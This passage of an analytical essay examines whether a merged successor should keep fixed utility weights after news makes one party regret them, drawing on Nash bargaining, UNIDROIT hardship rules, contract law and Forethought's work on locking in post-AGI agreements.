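Whatever they have agreed, a spouse can't hand over the ability to earn a wage, and a village household still harvests its own field, so each controls something it could use elsewhere. A successor that holds all the parties' assets doesn't face the pressure this creates. The household and village studies are therefore better evidence about partial mergers, in which each party keeps some resources or can take them back.

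Marriage under mutual-consent divorce is a closer parallel to a complete merger, since neither spouse can leave without the other's agreement. But a spouse can still stop cooperating without leaving. In 1993, Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak modelled couples who, if they fail to agree, stay married and each keep to a traditional role.

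## Should the weights be kept once one side regrets them?

Suppose A and B, unlike spouses or villagers, have handed everything to a successor with weights of 1:1. A coin toss then doubles A's productivity, and the successor gives B only 20% of the resource. B can't leave and has no threat to make, but it can still argue that the weights should change. A and B need to decide before the toss whether they accept that argument, because their answer affects what kind of successor they should build.

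### The quarrel over the aircraft carrier

The forum debate that produced the aircraft-carrier example also took up this question. One critic thought it obvious that efficient plans use the same exchange rate in every state, since varying the rate gives up possible gains. But the critic also distrusted this conclusion, because new information may show that the fixed rate no longer serves one party's goals.

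The critic then argued for keeping the weights: the parties may use new facts to find better ways of pursuing the goals they agreed on, but they may not revise their idea of what is fair. The critic compared this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. The critic also gave an argument for changing the weights. People invented fairness to get agents with different goals to cooperate, so perhaps the parties should strike a new bargain if the news calls for one. Otherwise one of the agents may have no reason left to cooperate except a promise it made when it knew less.

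A participant in another forum discussion described a case where the regret would be enormous. A coin toss decides whether a paperclip maximizer or a staple maximizer controls the universe. The winner can make either 10^10 of its own favourite item or 10^20 of the other's. Before the toss, both want a deal in which the winner makes the loser's item, because each would then have an even chance of getting ten billion times as many of its own. If the paperclip maximizer then wins, it has to make 10^20 staples and gets no paperclips.

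The participant thought it should go ahead, and compared the case to counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for money if you lose. If you win, it pays you far more, but only if it predicted that you would pay after losing. Agents who refuse to pay do worse on average, even though paying never helps an agent who has already lost.

### How far does each argument go?

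The best reason to keep the weights is that both parties expected to gain from them, but that gain depends on the odds. At weights of 1:1, B does better on average than with renewed bargaining only if its chance of being lucky is at least 41%. If B thought its chance was 50% but it was actually 30%, the fixed weights were worth 0.850 to it on average, and renewed bargaining 0.919. B can then fairly complain about the forecast, but not about how the coin landed.

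The argument that new facts shouldn't change the standard of fairness is weaker than it looks, because parties who bargain again also keep their standard. They apply Nash's rule both before and after the news, while the successor keeps the exchange rate between their utilities constant. The reason to prefer a constant exchange rate is that both parties expect more from it, so this argument reduces to the first.

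The veil of ignorance doesn't settle the matter either. Rawls thought people behind the veil would choose whatever was best for the person who ended up worst off. In the coin-toss example, they would equalize the parties' gains after the toss. People who maximize expected utility would choose the 80–20 plan instead. A and B are expected-utility maximizers, so the veil supports fixed weights in their case. But they hardly need that support, because they actually agreed to the plan, while agreement behind the veil is only hypothetical.

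Taken literally, the argument that fairness exists to make cooperation possible would rule out insurance. A homeowner whose house didn't burn down has paid a premium for nothing and would like the money back, but nobody could sell insurance if every such customer got a refund. People who don't yet know how things will turn out can cooperate only if the unlucky ones keep their side of the deal. The critic partly recognized this and compared the parties' commitments to lottery tickets that they trade with each other.

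If the deal still needs B's cooperation, the argument supports giving B enough to make cooperating worthwhile. That justifies a floor under B's utility, of the kind that limited commitment produces, but not a whole new bargain. After an irrevocable handover, the deal no longer needs B's cooperation, so the argument no longer justifies even the floor. Anyone who thinks B still deserves better must appeal to some other idea of fairness, such as a concern for whoever is worst off.

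### News that nobody considered

So far, A and B have known about the toss in advance. In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report on legal tools for agreements that must survive the arrival of advanced AI, O'Keefe distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from two worse problems. When you toss a coin, you know the possible results but not which one you will get. When you roll a die with an unknown number of sides, you don't even know whether a seven is possible. And if you are told you are going to Uzbekistan but have never been there, you know what will happen but may have little idea what it will be like. Two parties can easily plan for either result of a coin toss, but they can't plan for a result that hasn't occurred to them.

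If nobody had thought that productivity might double, B never received anything in return for taking the risk, because it had not negotiated a large share in any other state. A could reply that they both knew *something* unexpected would happen, and that it was as likely to favour one of them as the other. If so, the averages from the coin toss still apply.

This is a good reply if A and B were in similar positions. But if A was a research laboratory and B owned a forest, A was much more likely to become a hundred times as productive, and B could have seen that without knowing what the discovery would be. A bigger surprise also strengthens the case for fixed weights on average, while making the outcome far worse for whoever loses. Suppose each party had an even chance of being the one whose productivity rises a hundredfold. Fixed weights would then give each party 50.0 on average, compared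 with 35.7 under renewed bargaining, but the unlucky party would end up with 0.01 under fixed weights.

Contract lawyers draw a similar line between foreseeable and unforeseeable news. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 6*, part of an intergovernmental organization's model rules for international commercial contracts, entitles a party to request new talks in cases of "hardship". The event must have fundamentally upset the balance of the contract, and the party must have been unable to take it into account when signing. For example, suppose a company agrees to supply oil at a fixed price for five years despite political tensions in the region. If a war then drives up the price of oil, the company can't request new talks, because it could have foreseen this. But if a slowly weakening currency suddenly loses 80% of its value in a political crisis, a party whose price is in that currency normally can.

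By this standard, B has no claim after the coin toss, which it knew about and accepted. It would have a claim after a doubling that nobody could have anticipated, if a fall from 0.707 to 0.447 counts as fundamental. That seems about right, because a party that could foresee a risk could also have asked for something in return for accepting it.

### When a party's own goals change

Now suppose that what B wants changes, but nothing in the outside world does. The successor still maximizes the utility function B had at the merger. B may regret this more than any coin toss, because the successor uses B's share for things B no longer cares about.

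According to UNIDROIT's official comments, a party cannot claim hardship merely because it has changed its mind about what a performance is worth. One reason for A and B to adopt the same rule is that a party could change its goals on purpose. If the successor always used the parties' current utility functions, A could modify itself to care twice as much about everything and get 80% of the resource.

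Renewed bargaining prevents this trick, because Nash's rule ignores the scale of A's utility, but it allows another. If A stops having diminishing returns, so that its utility changes from √s to s, Nash's rule gives it two thirds of the resource instead of half. Measured by A's old utility, its share is then worth 0.816 instead of 0.707, so A would have a reason to become risk-neutral.

In a more innocent kind of change, B may think harder about its goals and realize that it had misunderstood them. If B expects this, it can ask for a utility function that depends on what it would want after careful reflection. The successor can then treat the result of the reflection as information about how to satisfy the old goal, without changing any weight. The parties would have to agree in advance how to scale the resulting utility function, for instance by always giving B's best and worst outcomes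 the same two numbers. Otherwise reflection could make B's utility function count for more or less than they had agreed.

### Deals that have to come early

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, argues that some deals are possible only while the parties share the same uncertainty, just as a house can't be insured against a lightning strike that has already happened. The paper considers deals about a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It responds to the common view that consequential agreements should wait until after an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress, when everyone will know more.

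In the main example, the United States and China both think each has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the winner can take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both countries care about the order of magnitude of their resources, so each one's utility is the base-10 logarithm of the units it controls. The gamble has an expected utility of (4 + 0)/2 = 2, the same as 100 units for certain. If they agree to share, each gets 5,000 units.

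Forethought measures the surplus from a deal as the 10,000 units minus the smallest guaranteed amounts the two countries would accept instead of the gamble. At even odds, the surplus is 9,800 units. If one country's chance of winning rises to 90%, it won't accept less than about 3,981 units, and the surplus falls to 6,016. At 99%, the surplus is 879. Both countries would accept an even split as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning.

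Waiting therefore shrinks the expected surplus, even if nobody knows which side the news will favour. If the odds are even today and tomorrow's news will raise one country's chance to 90%, the surplus will drop by more than a third whichever country that is. Forethought proves that the expected surplus falls from any starting odds, provided that both sides use the same probabilities and update them correctly. The leading side may still want to hold out because it expects its bargaining position to improve. In that case the trailing side can offer it a larger share for signing now, and both can be better off because the deal is worth more today.

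In this example, renewed bargaining would be disastrous for the loser. The winner can take everything without a deal, so Nash's rule leaves the loser with its single unit, while a successor with weights of 1:1 would still split the resources evenly. Renewed bargaining protected B after the coin toss only because both parties would have got nothing if the talks failed. Anyone who wants to reopen a deal to help the weaker party should first check what that party would get without one.

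Forethought takes the case for waiting seriously. Many people who make such deals will regret them, as the losers of any bet do. That alone isn't a problem, but it's worse if they realize they reasoned badly even given what they knew at the time. Someone might sell a claim to future resources because they can't imagine wanting more than they have, and later think of many uses for those resources. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

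Forethought suggests limiting such mistakes by testing whether people understand the deals they sign and capping the share of their future resources they can stake, perhaps at 10%. Judges could also void a deal that was clearly unwise when the parties made it, though they would have to tell a mistake from ordinary regret. In the coin-toss example, B should be able to escape the deal if the evidence available at the merger showed that its chance of winning was 30%, but not if it had an even chance and lost.

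Enforcement is a harder problem. No higher authority can hold two great powers to a deal, and a country about to take control of everything needn't worry about sanctions or its reputation. The two countries could grow at the same pace, so that neither gets far enough ahead to gain by cheating. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, but one might build the decisive technology in secret. They could also build AI systems that punish violations, or a joint military force controlled by AI systems bound to the treaty. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but more hopeful than not, and favours gradually allowing the safest kinds of early deal.

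Some readers preferred a full merger. Commenting on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum summary of the paper, OscarD proposed that the two countries build one superintelligence together, with some influence for each side's values. This would remove the need for a separate enforcer and avoid the risk of war between the two. Michael Dickens replied that if the countries could cooperate that well, they should agree not to build a superintelligence until there was a broad consensus on how to do it safely. A joint superintelligence solves the enforcement problem only if its builders know how to give it the goals they agreed on.

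### Learning about the world and learning about each other

How much waiting harms the parties also depends on what they expect to learn. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "equilibrium"* examines two AIs, Alice and Bob, that can commit to bargaining programs. Each program sets a demand, which can depend on the other's program. If Bob read Alice's program before choosing his own, he could more easily avoid incompatible demands and a damaging conflict. But Alice could anticipate this and write a program that demands more from anyone who looked first. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking and accept some risk of conflict.

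So Bob can lose by learning about Alice's commitments, much as the two countries lose by learning who will win, but he can gain by learning which programs are possible or what he really wants. A party would like to postpone its commitments until it has learned this useful information, without leaving itself open to pressure in the meantime.

In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), AIs can commit in stages. An AI can make a partial commitment early, such as never accepting less than half, and choose its full program after it has thought more or found better ways to commit. It can also hand its remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. A and B could similarly fix the weights at the merger and leave the successor to work out, by an agreed method, what each of them would want after reflection.

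In the discussion of Forethought's paper, Owen Cotton-Barratt went further. He suggested that if the parties can trust a wiser judge to cancel bad deals, perhaps they should agree only on general principles of exchange and let wiser people work out fair terms later. O'Keefe draws a related conclusion from contract law, that agreements that have to survive radical change may need to bind the parties to later decisions made under standards they set now. In one of O'Keefe's examples, a wartime ban on lighting at night made a long-term rental of a neon sign useless to the customer. A contract that refers such cases to an arbitrator can deal with a ban neither side foresaw.

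The danger of revising the weights later is that whoever is powerful by then will influence the decision. A reader of O'Keefe's report worried that if one group becomes dominant, everyone else will want it to keep its earlier promises, and flexible terms make it less certain to do so. O'Keefe granted that flexibility is sometimes not worth this risk. Flexibility is safest when the later decision concerns facts or the meaning of a goal, and most dangerous when it concerns the exchange rate between the parties, since a dominant party would most like to change that.

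### What does each design cost?

The table compares the main designs in the coin-toss example by what each party expects before the toss and what the unlucky party gets in the worst case. The last two columns give the same figures for parties without diminishing returns, whose utility is their share times their productivity.

| Design | Expected utility, square-root returns | Worst case, square-root returns | Expected utility, linear returns | Worst case, linear returns |
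|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights of 1:1 | 1.118 | 0.447 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed weights, but nobody gets less than a quarter | 1.116 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| Renewed bargaining | 1.061 | 0.707 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Equal gains after the toss | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| One side, drawn at random, gets everything | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The random draw is never better than renewed bargaining here and is usually worse. Each of the other designs lowers expected utility but improves the worst case.

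A party that maximizes expected utility has already accounted for the worst case. The square root reflects how much A and B dislike a small share, so marking down fixed weights again for the bad outcome would count that dislike twice. Both should choose the first row, given their own goals.

The worst case still matters for two reasons. The parties may have the odds wrong, as when B's real chance was 30%, and a party with very little to lose may try to sabotage the successor if it finds a way. With square-root returns, a floor of a quarter partly addresses both problems. It raises the worst case by 0.053 and lowers each party's expected utility by only 0.002. Moving from that floor to renewed bargaining raises the worst case by another 0.207 but lowers expected utility by another 0.055, about seven times as much for each unit gained in the worst case.

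The floor is sometimes a worse deal. With linear returns, it reduces each party's expected utility by an eighth. With square-root returns, it reduces expected utility by 13% if the lucky party becomes a hundred times as productive, because a quarter of the resource is then much more valuable in that party's hands. A floor of 1% would reduce it by only 0.4% in that case and still raise the unlucky party's utility from 0.01 to 0.1. If A and B don't know how large the surprise might be, they should probably choose a low floor.

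### Clauses that reopen the deal

The parties could also list in advance the events that would reopen the deal, and keep the weights fixed otherwise. They could then treat a foreseen change in productivity differently from, say, the discovery that one of their goals is physically impossible.

Such a clause has to specify what happens if the new talks fail. If the successor carries on as before, B's right to reopen the deal is worthless. If the deal collapses, B gets a strong bargaining position and may demand too much. UNIDROIT's rules fall between these outcomes. The party in difficulty can request talks but normally has to keep performing the contract in the meantime. If the talks fail, either party can go to court, and the judge can end the contract, adapt it or leave it as it stands. A and B would need an arbitrator that neither of them can influence, or a formula in the successor that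 serves the same purpose.

A more serious problem is that a party may cause an event on the list. Suppose A's productivity has doubled, and an accident at a certain factory would reopen the deal and lead to an even split. That would raise B's utility from 0.447 to 0.707, so B would give up as much as 0.260 to cause the accident. If causing it takes 0.2, and the same is true for A when B's productivity doubles, each party's expected utility before the toss is only 0.961, which is lower than if they had planned from the start to bargain again.

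One remedy is to list only events that the parties can't cause. UNIDROIT requires that the event be beyond the control of the party that invokes it, but this is hard to check if a party can act in secret. The parties can also make reopening less rewarding. If the accident raised B's share only to a quarter, B would gain 0.053 and wouldn't give up 0.2 to get it.

A clause can also discourage useful effort. Suppose A still controls its own research and can double its productivity by giving up 0.9 units of utility. If a doubling reopens the deal, A's utility rises from 0.707 to 1.414. That gain is less than 0.9, so A does nothing. With fixed weights, A's utility rises to 1.789, so it goes ahead. But B loses 0.260, so the sum of their utilities rises by only 0.822, less than A gave up. Fixed weights can therefore make a party put too much effort into becoming productive if it makes the decision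 itself. The successor would have rejected the project because it counts B's loss.

An expiry date is a simpler way to reopen a deal because nobody can trigger it. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, a study of a random sample of international agreements, found that states were more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they faced more uncertainty and were more risk-averse. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove to be. But as Forethought points out, parties who know that a deal is about to expire may compete to strengthen their positions before the new talks begin. The new terms will then favour whoever is stronger, and the parties lose much of the insurance they wanted from the original deal.

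Programs that can read each other might avoid some of these problems. *Taboo "equilibrium"* mentions "renegotiation programs", which renegotiate incompatible demands, but only with a counterpart that would have made the same demands of a program that never renegotiates. A counterpart that asks for more because it expects a second round of talks doesn't get one. A and B could apply the same idea to a reopening clause by having the successor check whether a party would have acted the same way without the clause. The successor would have to be able to inspect how each party makes its decisions, which is plausible for some AIs but much less so for people or governments.
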